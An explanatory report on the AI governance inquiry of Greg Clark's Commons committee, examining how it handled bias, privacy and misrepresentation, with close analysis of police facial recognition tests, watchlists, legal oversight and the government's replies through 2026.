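# Bias, privacy and misrepresentation in the AI governance reports of Greg Clark's Commons committee

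## The committee's inquiry and the three challenges it put first

AI governance is the body of laws, regulators, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. From October 2022 to May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the UK Parliament, examined how the UK should govern AI. Its chair was Greg Clark, the Conservative MP for Tunbridge Wells and a former business secretary. The committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), appeared in August 2023 and named twelve challenges that AI governance must meet. The first three concern harms to individuals. An AI system can treat people unfairly because of the group they belong to, identify them and expose their personal information, and fabricate what they say and do. The final report, *Governance of artificial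 intelligence (AI)* (2024), proposed a response to all twelve challenges and came out just over five weeks before a general election.

### The inquiry

A select committee is a small cross-party group of MPs who hold no government post. Each main department has one that examines its spending, administration and policy. The committee can summon witnesses and papers, question people in public and publish its conclusions. It cannot change the law, and ministers may reject its recommendations, but they must reply in writing, by convention within two months.

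Clark chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinised the department that wrote the government's AI policy, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Six of its eleven members were Conservatives, the party then in power, four were Labour and one belonged to the Scottish National Party. A chair leads the questioning and proposes the draft report, but the members have to agree it. According to the minutes of 19 July 2023, printed with the interim report, Clark proposed the draft and the eight members present agreed all 124 paragraphs, with no vote recorded. Five of the eight were Conservatives, and the text they agreed included a call for a law that their government did not yet want.

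The committee launched the inquiry on 20 October 2022. Its original description, still on the UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, lists biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions among the concerns, but does not mention fabricated speech or images. Written evidence was due by 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public. The committee published more than 100 written submissions.

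Hearings began in January 2023. By the interim report, the committee had questioned 24 people over six days, among them machine-learning researchers, executives from Google and Microsoft, a science teacher, the general secretary of the actors' union and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence. It published its first findings before finishing the inquiry because the technology was moving so quickly. By the final report, it had questioned 33 people. The later witnesses included the heads of several regulators and Michelle Donelan, the science secretary.

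### Twelve challenges, and the wording of the first three

The twelve challenges are bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to computing power, "black box" systems that cannot explain their results, open-source code, intellectual property and copyright, liability for harm, employment, international coordination, and the possibility that AI threatens human life, which the committee called the existential challenge. The committee gave no reason for the order, but in 2024 it wrote that policy on existential risk should not crowd out "the here and now", and witnesses could already describe bias, breaches of privacy and misrepresentation from experience.

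The committee gave each challenge a one-sentence heading and rewrote the headings for the final report. The table paraphrases them, with the committee's own words in quotation marks.

| Challenge | Interim report, August 2023 | Final report, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can "introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable" | Developers and deployers "must not merely acknowledge" the bias inherent in datasets; they "must take steps to mitigate its effects" |
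| Privacy | AI can let others identify individuals and use their personal information "in ways beyond what the public wants" | Privacy and data protection frameworks must take account of AI's growing capability and spread, and "ensure the right balance is struck" |
| Misrepresentation | AI can generate material that "deliberately misrepresents someone's behaviour, opinions or character" | People who use AI to misrepresent others, or let this "take place unchallenged", "must be held accountable" |

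The committee worded its 2023 headings as warnings about what AI can do and its 2024 headings as duties, some firmer than others. On bias, it named developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that put them to use, as responsible. It also narrowed the problem to datasets, although Adrian Joseph of the telecoms company BT had told it in 2023 that bias could also enter through algorithms and the people who write them.

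In its privacy challenge, the committee first measured misuse against what the public wants, but later asked for a balance between privacy and the benefits of AI. It placed the duty on "frameworks", which left open who has to act. It also dropped the word "deliberately" from the misrepresentation challenge and extended responsibility to those who let a fabrication stand. This matters for online platforms, which rarely make deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video of real people saying or doing what they did not) but do carry them. Coverage of misrepresentation grew from three numbered paragraphs in 2023 to nine in 2024, while bias went from three to five and privacy from six to five.

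The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee changed its requests along with the headings. In the interim report, it made no separate recommendation on any of the three challenges. It described the problems and told the government to set out how it would address each of the twelve. In the final report, it called for independent testing for bias before a system goes into use, detailed guidance and sanctions from regulators on privacy, and penalties for platforms that were slow to remove election deepfakes. It called these proposals its "starter for ten", a British television quiz phrase that here means a first attempt.

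### The policy the committee was answering

Both reports responded to a government white paper, a formal statement of proposed policy, of March 2023. In it the government set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The government planned to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would interpret the principles for their own sectors, with some central support from government. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, would deal with AI in lending, and the Information Commissioner's Office with the personal data it used. The government did not plan to create a new AI statute or regulator, at least at first.

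The committee thought it sensible to start with existing regulators, since new ones take time to build, but it had doubts about powers, coordination and money. If a biased system breaks equality or data protection law, someone can act under that law. The white paper's principle of "fairness" has no statute behind it, so it gives regulators no new offence or penalty to enforce. The committee therefore asked the government to check which regulators lacked the powers they needed. It also pointed out that some of AI's problems, including the acceleration of existing biases, fall to more than one regulator, which makes it easy for each to leave them to another.

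In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' expertise in AI. The committee called this "clearly insufficient". It calculated that if the money were split evenly among the 14 regulators that the government had asked for plans, each would get about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

### Whether to legislate

In its interim report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would set out the government's legislation for the coming session. Its argument was mainly about timing. The session would be the last before the election, and if the government missed it, a new law was unlikely to pass until late 2025. The committee feared that by then foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act could have become the standard everyone followed.

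The committee had a modest bill in mind. Ministers had already said they expected at some point to require regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles, and the committee treated that commitment as reason enough to legislate. The duty would make regulators consider fairness when making decisions, but it would not by itself stop anyone from using a biased system.

By May 2024 the committee had softened its position, partly because the session had run out. It said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing laws and voluntary promises from AI companies proved insufficient. The government should also say what would trigger that decision, and report to Parliament every quarter on whether the conditions had been met. But the committee's example triggers, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, measure how capable a model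 is, so they would not detect a recruitment tool that marks down women. The committee was firmer about one law, a criminal offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, which it told the next government to introduce if the current bill fell.

### The election and the two replies

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced on 22 May 2024 that the general election would be on 4 July. The committee ordered its report to be printed the next day and published it on 28 May. In its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it called this the last report of the 2019–24 Parliament. The text has some signs of haste. One passage still refers to an election "expected this year", and the committee addressed some recommendations to the government, some to its successor and some to both. Clark did not stand again and Labour won, so ministers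 from another party replied to a committee with a new chair.

Clark's committee had received only one reply, which it published on 16 November 2023, eleven weeks after the interim report, in a special report titled *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The King's Speech nine days earlier had contained no AI bill. Ministers wrote that they wanted to learn more about what the models could do and what risks they carried "rather than rushing to legislate". According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, they also pointed to work already under way, including a new unit to monitor AI risks across government, and then went through the committee's nine recommendations and twelve challenges. Donelan was blunter in person. According to the UK Parliament transcript of 13 December 2023, she predicted that every country would eventually pass an AI law, but insisted that Britain should understand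 the risks "before we lurch to legislate".

The second reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), appeared on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the final report. Labour ministers answered all 62 recommendations and went further than the committee had on legislation. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) that the government agreed AI-specific law was necessary and would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The government also promised a statutory basis for the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. In *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025.

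For bias, privacy and misrepresentation, the scope of this promise matters more than its timing. It covered the development of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", which a face-matching camera or a voice-cloning program need not use. For most other cases, in a passage that Whittaker quotes, the government preferred to rely on "existing expert regulators", which it said understood their own sectors best. Even if Labour's bill had passed on schedule, it would probably have left most of the three challenges with existing regulators, where the Conservatives' white paper had put them.

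### The promised bill in late 2026

It has not passed. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Britain still relied on existing laws and regulators and had no single AI statute, though a government spokesperson said that ministers should not assume this would always be enough. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

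Ministers did seek powers by another route that month, tabling a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give them wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It differs greatly from the bill promised in January 2025, and even more from the due-regard duty that Clark's committee wanted in 2023.

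A different Commons committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, took up the question in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory right to examine models and of any power to halt their deployment. The committee confirmed that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which Labour had promised to regulate.

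Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's answer on television on 6 December 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he rejected a new law on frontier AI and opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Reynolds argued that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it legislated, and that no country could regulate them alone. Byrne thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

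## How bias enters AI systems and how it can be measured

An AI system is biased, in the sense that worried Clark's committee, if it gives members of one group worse results than others for no good reason. Developers seldom intend this. They usually build such systems by machine learning. They show a program many past examples, such as CVs marked with whether the applicant got the job, and the program adjusts itself until its answers fit them. If prejudice shaped the old decisions, the program learns it as part of the pattern.

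### From human records to unequal outcomes

Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told MPs in January 2023 that developers cannot avoid bias by finding neutral data, because people collect data for a purpose and decide what is worth measuring and which categories to use. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that a machine trained on biased data "will faithfully reproduce that bias". As an example, he said Amazon had to admit in 2018 that its hiring algorithm favoured men over women even when their CVs were otherwise identical.

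Osborne added that better data would not be enough, because a system pursues the goal its developers wrote down, which may differ from the one they intended. He told the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. An employer makes a similar mistake if it wants good engineers but tells a tool to find people who resemble its current ones. Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher who appeared with Osborne, said that a model that looks for the simplest explanation may also infer from data with few female chief executives that women do not do that sort of job. These mechanisms fit what Adrian Joseph of BT told the committee about bias in algorithms and the people who write them.

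Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes open licensing, warned of discrimination "in critical areas affecting people's lives". The examples in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report came largely from written submissions. They included face recognition that works less well for some ethnic groups, employment tools that associate women's names with traditionally female roles, and racial bias in insurance pricing. An insurer can introduce racial bias without asking anyone's race. If it charges more in postcodes where mostly people from one ethnic group live, that group will pay more on average. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether the higher prices reflect a real difference in claims.

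Unequal outcomes can also feed back into the data. Lewis Silkin's *A change is hopefully gonna come* (2022), a law firm's note on guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gives the example of a police force that arrests young people and Black people more than others. Both groups are then overrepresented in its photographs of suspects, and if the force trains face recognition software on those photographs, it reinforces the existing bias. However, training on extra photographs of a group may help software to tell its members apart, while adding the photographs to a database that police search exposes more of the group to false matches.

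### Testing the Metropolitan Police's software

The most detailed measurement of bias the committee heard about was of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The committee discussed it under privacy. The software, made by the Japanese company NEC, extracts features from each face and gives every comparison a similarity score. If the score reaches the face-match threshold, the system alerts an officer.

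Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the test for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. You can't count a camera's mistakes in an ordinary crowd without knowing who the passers-by are. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) explains that the laboratory therefore used 405 people whose identities it knew. Most came from agencies that supply acting extras, and some were police cadets. In July and August 2022 they walked repeatedly past police cameras among real crowds in London and Cardiff, and staff scanned a barcode on their badges after each walk. The walks produced about 4,000 recognition opportunities.

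The laboratory later replayed the video against test watchlists. To find false matches, it used 178,000 "filler" custody photographs of other people, so any match with a recruit had to be wrong. It added the recruits' own photographs to find correct matches. The filler list contained roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It was about 20 times as long as any watchlist police had used, because false matches are rare and a list of normal length would have produced too few to compare.

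Two rates summarise the results. The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises, and the false positive identification rate is the share of people not on it whom the system wrongly matches. At a threshold of 0.60, the software's default, the true positive rate was 89% and the false positive rate was 0.30%. The chance of a false match rises roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so Mansfield divided the false positive rate by 17.8 to get an estimate of about 0.017%, or one person in 6,000, for a watchlist of 10,000.

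A higher threshold requires stronger evidence that two faces belong to the same person. This reduces false matches, but the system also misses more of the people police are looking for.

| Face-match threshold | Recognised when on the list | Asian recruits wrongly matched | Black recruits wrongly matched | White recruits wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
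| 0.60 | 89% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of recognition opportunities | | 26% | 29% | 45% |

The recognition rate at 0.60 breaks the trend because the laboratory also relaxed the settings for detecting faces in that run. Without this change, the software recognised 85% and wrongly matched six people.

The bias is clear at a threshold of 0.56, where Black recruits accounted for 22 of the 33 people wrongly matched but only 29% of the opportunities for a wrong match. The software wrongly matched about one in five Black recruits at least once, compared with fewer than one in 50 White recruits. Raising the threshold removes doubtful matches, which fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people, until so few remain that the difference has little practical effect, even though the software is no better at telling Black faces apart.

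### What seven wrong matches can show

At 0.60 the software wrongly matched seven recruits, none of them White. The laboratory judged that the imbalance was not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it, and called the system equitable at that setting. But seven people are too few to rule out bias. About two of the seven would be expected to be Black if everyone ran the same risk, and about three if Black people ran twice the risk of everyone else. Three were Black, but a difference of one person is too small to show whether the risk was equal or doubled.

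The laboratory's verdict also looks generous. White recruits supplied 45% of the opportunities, so if the risks were equal, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven people wrongly matched was White. All seven were aged 21 to 30, an age group that supplied about a quarter of the opportunities. Patterns picked out after seeing the results tend to look stronger than they are, but the ethnic pattern also appears at 0.58, where the software wrongly matched 15 people and again none was White.

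The system also came close to failing on the other kind of error, recognising 83% of Black women on the list and 90% of everyone else. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5.1% of the time, just above the laboratory's 5% cut-off. The laboratory counted any difference that was not statistically significant as equitable, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. Mansfield was more careful in front of MPs. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from May, he compared the problem to checking whether a coin is fair and said, "You could never show that there is no bias."

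Mansfield also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he believed the thresholds at which bias appeared were "outside those that the Met police has been deploying". The campaign group Big Brother Watch disputed this. The committee recorded that the group had seen documents showing that the Met frequently used thresholds below 0.6, and as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. The group added that the force's policy still appeared to let the threshold vary. Mansfield may have been right about recent practice and Big Brother Watch about the past, when the Met probably used an earlier version of the software. Even so, the laboratory's finding at 0.60 protects the public only if police use that threshold or a higher one.

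Error rates also depend on who is on the watchlist. For a list of 10,000 that reflected the Met's arrests, Mansfield estimated that at a match threshold of 0.56 the software would wrongly match one Black woman in 920 but fewer than one White woman in 10,000. Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, asked the Met for a demographic breakdown of its real lists. Lindsey Chiswick, its director of intelligence, said the force had none because it deletes each list after use and has no policing reason to analyse it. Without that breakdown, nobody can work out these rates for the lists police actually used.

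### Were 81% of the people flagged innocent?

Butler also asked Chiswick whether it was true that 81% of the people flagged by live facial recognition were innocent. Chiswick did not recognise the figure and replied that the Met's six deployments so far in 2023 had produced four true alerts and no false ones. Butler gave no source for her figure, which probably comes from a 2019 University of Essex study of the Met's early trials.

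The 81% is a share of alerts, whereas the laboratory's false positive rate is a share of passers-by. Suppose that 10,000 people walk past a camera and three of them are on the watchlist. According to Mansfield, earlier versions of the software recognised about 72% of people on the list and wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 of the rest. They would produce about two correct alerts and ten false ones, so about 82% of the alerts would be wrong even though the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of passers-by. This happens because so few passers-by are on the watchlist that even a small error rate among the rest produces more false alerts than correct ones.

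With the newer software's rates at 0.60, the same crowd would produce nearly three correct alerts and between one and two false ones, so about 38% of alerts would be wrong. That is a large improvement, but an officer would still have good reason to doubt an alert.

Chiswick's count of zero false alerts covered only a short period. If half of all alerts were false, there would still be a one in 16 chance of four correct ones in a row. The laboratory estimated that 24,000 to 38,000 people passed the cameras on each of its days in Oxford Street. At one false match per 6,000 people, a crowd that size would produce four to six false alerts a day. To record none in six deployments, the Met must have had smaller crowds, a stricter threshold or good luck. Butler's figure and Chiswick's can both be correct, but neither is a reliable estimate of how often the system went wrong in 2023.

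### Later tests of police software

Mansfield had told the committee that retrospective facial recognition, which searches a stored database for a match to an earlier image, showed no errors and so no bias. In his test of NEC's software, the right person was the top match every time. That result covered only searches for people who were in the database. When the laboratory searched for people who were not, 17 recruits were wrongly matched with a score of 0.56 or more, and 11 of them were Black. At the time, the Met also ran its retrospective searches through the Police National Database, which uses software from another company, Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 face searches on that database each month against some 19 million custody photographs.

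The National Physical Laboratory also tested Cognitec's software on the same pool of recruits, and the government published the results in December 2025 in *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The software again looked nearly perfect when the right person was in the database, ranking them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The bias appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a wrong face in 0.04% of these searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The average for Black people conceals a large difference between men, at 0.4%, and women, at 9.9%.

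At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people. The threshold therefore affects whether false matches or missed matches are spread unequally across ethnic groups. In this kind of search, a false match may make a suspect of someone in the database whose face resembles the one police are looking for.

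The Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. The laboratory did not test those checks, so its error rates do not measure how many people police wrongly investigated. The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm that it said could run without significant differences between groups, and planned to try it in operations in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter and expected that work to begin by the end of March.

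In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory reported on another live system, made by Corsight, in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, the system recognised 89% of people on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000, about one passer-by in 5,700 would trigger a false alert. Recognition ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only three recruits, one Asian and two Black, triggered false alerts against the full list of 180,000, so this test has the same weakness as the 2023 test. At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts were significant, and the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the College of Policing's suggested limit of one in 1,000. The laboratory called the system inequitable at that setting.

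### Independent testing and published bias statistics

To address bias, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended in its final report that government and regulators require deployers to submit AI systems to "robust, independent testing and performance analysis" before use. It also recommended requiring developers and deployers to summarise what they had done about bias in training data and to publish statistics on bias in their systems' outputs, much as companies report pay gaps. Focusing on outputs makes sense for models whose reasoning nobody can fully explain.

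The police tests make a good case for the first recommendation, mainly because they show what happens when testing comes late. Police had been able to search the national database by face since 2013, but the Home Office did not commission the laboratory's test until winter 2023. The Court of Appeal had already found South Wales Police at fault in 2020 for failing to check its live facial recognition software for bias, as the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *AI and equality law* recounts. But an advance test covers only the version and settings tested. NEC's software passed at a setting of 0.60 and showed clear bias at 0.56, so a testing rule would need to hold deployers to the approved settings or make them test again, which the committee did not address.

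Publishing bias statistics is harder than the comparison with pay suggests. Regulations set out how British employers must calculate a gender pay gap, chiefly as the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay as a share of men's. Bias has no equivalent formula, and reasonable measures of it can conflict. For example, a recruitment tool might assess 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in group A and 20 in group B.

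| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All applicants selected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, so its owner could report no bias. Yet it selects far fewer people from group B, and half of those it does select are unqualified. To close the gap in selection, the employer would have to take 18 more people from group B. Only four qualified applicants remain there, so at least 14 would be unqualified, and the error rates would no longer match. As long as the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all of these measures equal. The count of qualified people may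 also come from biased records, which would make even the equal error rates misleading.

A company free to choose its own measure could pick the most flattering one, so regulators would have to choose a measure for each use of AI and require companies to publish the number of cases behind it. For face recognition, companies would also have to publish the threshold and the size of the watchlist. With these requirements, the committee's proposal is still worthwhile, because the laboratory's tables showed differences that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

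### The government's reply

In its January 2025 reply, the government answered the committee's points on specific challenges mainly by citing work already under way. Whittaker mentions the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of AI systems in the public sector, and a consultation on guidance for managing AI. The register is mandatory for central departments and is being extended to about 85 other public bodies. People can use it to find out that a system exists, which is useful but much less informative than a published error rate for each group.

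Later that year an MP asked about a duty on developers and deployers to disclose biases they discover, similar to the rules for medicines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 26 November, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), offered no such duty. He pointed to existing data protection, competition and equality law, and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had supported new ways of tackling bias. He added that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, though he described its work with companies as addressing risks to national security. Asked the same day about standard tests for bias in datasets, he again began by citing existing law. On 24 December he gave much the same answer to a question about legislating against bias designed into chatbots, writing that equality and data protection law already applied.

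Existing law forbids much of the discrimination that the committee had in mind, but people can use it only if they find out that a system has treated them unfairly. A rejected job applicant sees one decision and cannot compare it with thousands of others. Until the laboratory's figures came out, a Black woman whose photograph is in the Police National Database could not have known how much more often its software returned false matches in searches for Black women.

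## How AI identifies people and uses their data

Even a perfectly accurate face recognition system would raise privacy concerns, because police could use it to check everyone in a street without suspecting any of them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, treated this as a separate risk from inaccuracy in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2023. The privacy section of the committee's interim report draws almost entirely on that hearing, which was mostly about the police.

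### From the watchlist to an officer's decision

Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police described to MPs how the force deploys live facial recognition. Officers first choose a place where they have evidence of serious crime. They had recently gone to Camden, in north London, because of gang violence, knifepoint robberies and a shooting that January. They then build a watchlist for that deployment, mainly of people who might be nearby and are wanted for particular types of crime or on court warrants. A superintendent has to approve it. The lists usually held 8,000 or 9,000 images, and the one for the coronation of Charles III had just over 10,000.

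On the day, police put up signs and park a van fitted with cameras. The software measures each face in view and checks it against the watchlist. If it finds no match, it deletes the face at once, and the officers in the van see only a pixelated image. If it finds a match, it sends both pictures to the phone of an officer nearby, who decides whether they show the same person and whether to stop that person. The Met can keep the match for 31 days, or longer if a court needs it, and deletes the watchlist within 24 hours.

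Chiswick said that the Met did "not collect data" in these deployments, but this is true only in that the Met does not keep most of the data. The software has to measure a person's face before it can rule them out, and British judges had already held that this interferes with the person's private life even if the police delete the result immediately.

The watchlists were also less targeted than Chiswick's word "bespoke" suggests. She said she would not put someone from Newcastle on a list for Camden, because police need some reason to think a person might be in the area. But once police had a good reason to deploy, they could add other people to the list. At the coronation, they were mainly looking for people with a fixation who might do harm, but the list could also include people wanted for unrelated offences.

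The Met's six deployments so far in 2023, three of them at the coronation, had produced four true alerts, which led to two arrests. Officers decided that the other two people did not need arresting. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether the Met could show that it was catching more wanted people than it would have otherwise. Chiswick had no such comparison, but replied that the technology was not meant for mass arrests and pointed to its deterrent effect and the approval of local shopkeepers.

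### Could police link all of London's cameras?

Clark asked whether every CCTV camera in London was being used to look for the people on the watchlist. Chiswick said no, because the cameras on the van connect only to computers inside it. He then asked whether police could in principle link the whole network to a watchlist but had chosen not to, or were unable to. She thought it was probably technically possible, but said the law constrained the police.

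Aaron Bell, a Conservative member, asked whether linking the cameras might be justified to find one very dangerous escaped criminal, since police already linked cameras that read number plates. Chiswick did not rule it out, but she said that police would have to consider how likely they were to find the person, and that faces were more sensitive than number plates. As she described the law, police could search citywide if they could justify it, which they might be able to do in a serious enough case.

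No Act of Parliament set specific rules for police use of live facial recognition. Police relied on the common law, the law made by judges, which gives them broad powers to prevent and detect crime. They also had to comply with general statutes. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires any interference with private life to have a clear legal basis and be proportionate to its purpose. The Data Protection Act 2018 restricts the use of biometric data such as facial measurements, and the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups.

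Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the leading case. He objected to South Wales Police scanning crowds in Cardiff, where he had been Christmas shopping in 2017 and protesting in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the common law gave police enough power to use the cameras, but ruled that the force had left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to look for them. Chiswick said that the Met had based its own rules on this judgment.

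Bridges lost his argument that the scans were disproportionate, which matters for Clark's question. The court found that their effect on him was negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. On this reasoning, a bigger crowd does not make a deployment harder to justify. A linked network would also scan the same people repeatedly as they moved around the city, which the court did not have to consider.

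### Who should set the limits

Chiswick wanted simpler oversight and opposed a separate law for each technology, which she thought would be out of date by the time it passed. She said she would not mind a camera briefly checking her own face, but accepted that others might.

Birtwistle answered that, without proper regulation, nobody could guarantee that police systems would be accurate or that their use would stay proportionate. He proposed making a single body within the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, responsible for all biometric technology. This body would keep a public register of public sector systems, require them to meet scientific standards and help assess whether each use was proportionate. Marion Oswald, a legal academic who chaired the data ethics committee of West Midlands Police, complained that many bodies were involved but none had overall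 responsibility. She wanted a statutory framework with independent advisers who would follow a system from first proposal to use on the street.

Big Brother Watch told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in written evidence that existing laws protected people's rights, but that police using live facial recognition often failed to respect them. If that is right, a new regulator would need the power to inspect and stop deployments, since more guidance would have little effect.

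At the time, the Conservative government planned to reduce oversight through a data protection bill. It would have abolished the surveillance camera code of practice and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who monitors police use of these technologies. Birtwistle pointed out that even with the code in force, the Court of Appeal had found the rules inadequate in the Bridges case. The bill fell when the 2024 election was called, and Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, kept both the commissioner and the code.

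### The committee's answer, tried on Croydon

In its final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that regulators and deployers should keep "the right balance" between privacy and the benefits of AI, and that this balance would depend on the context and the relevant law. It recommended that each sector's regulator publish detailed guidance on how to strike it. If a deployer failed to strike this balance or broke the law, the committee said, the regulator should impose sanctions or prohibit the system.

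The recommendation has some merit, because a regulator that can ban a system has more influence than one that can only advise. But it does not fit policing well, since no single regulator was in charge. Birtwistle told MPs that a House of Lords inquiry had counted 30 bodies with some responsibility for police technology. The committee did not say which of them should write the guidance or have the power to stop a deployment.

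It also gave no indication of how much privacy a given benefit was worth. The Met later tried out fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Those arrested included suspects in rape and kidnapping cases. Someone who thinks a momentary scan does a passer-by almost no harm will think the arrests easily justify the scans. But Dawn Butler compared an image of a face to a fingerprint, and few people would want police to fingerprint 2,700 shoppers for each arrest. Both sides could accept the committee's principle and the Met's figures and still disagree about whether the Croydon trial was justified.

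Oswald had warned MPs that police could easily argue that they needed a tool and that using it was therefore proportionate, without asking whether a less intrusive method would do. That question is more useful than a general call for balance because evidence can help to answer it. In Croydon, answering it would mean finding out how many of the 173 people the police could have found at home or at work.

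The figures published so far do not answer Stringer's question from 2023. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reported that crime in Croydon had fallen by 10.5% on the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. It did not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras, so the cameras may have caused all, some or none of the fall.

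### What the Information Commissioner can do

In October 2023, John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, told the committee that his office had tried to make sure everyone in the AI supply chain, from model developers to companies selling applications, knew their duties under data protection law. In its AI strategy, published the following April, his office said that facial recognition must be proportionate and "strike the correct balance" between intrusion and purpose. A month later, the committee called for the right balance, largely repeating the regulator's own test.

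Carol Monaghan, the committee's Scottish National Party member, asked Chiswick whether the commissioner's office scrutinised the Met or just advised it. Chiswick said the office gave "very helpful guidance" and did look at how the Met handled data. She left it to the office to say whether, if the Conservatives' bill gave it the surveillance camera commissioner's role, it would scrutinise police as closely as that commissioner did.

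The commissioner can already fine organisations and order them to stop using data, but enforcement can take years. In 2022 the office fined Clearview AI about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. The American company had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face search engine. A tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023, the month Edwards appeared before the committee, and a higher tribunal sided with him two years later. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported that the company was still fighting the case in October 2026. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, which affects whether British law applies to a foreign company, and that having to delete the data could end its business.

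The Labour government's reply to the committee in January 2025 left existing regulators to oversee most uses of AI. For privacy, that mainly meant the Information Commissioner's Office. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed that June, provides for a new Information Commission, run by a board, to replace the office. The Act also gives organisations more freedom to let computers make important decisions alone, as long as people can challenge the result and ask for a human to review it. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information, including biometric data. These rules have little effect on live facial recognition, because a police officer decides whether to stop someone.

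### The High Court's ruling on the Met

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, estimated from police figures that police had scanned about 3 million faces in 2025 by October. She added that fewer than one scan in 1,000 led to an identification and an arrest.

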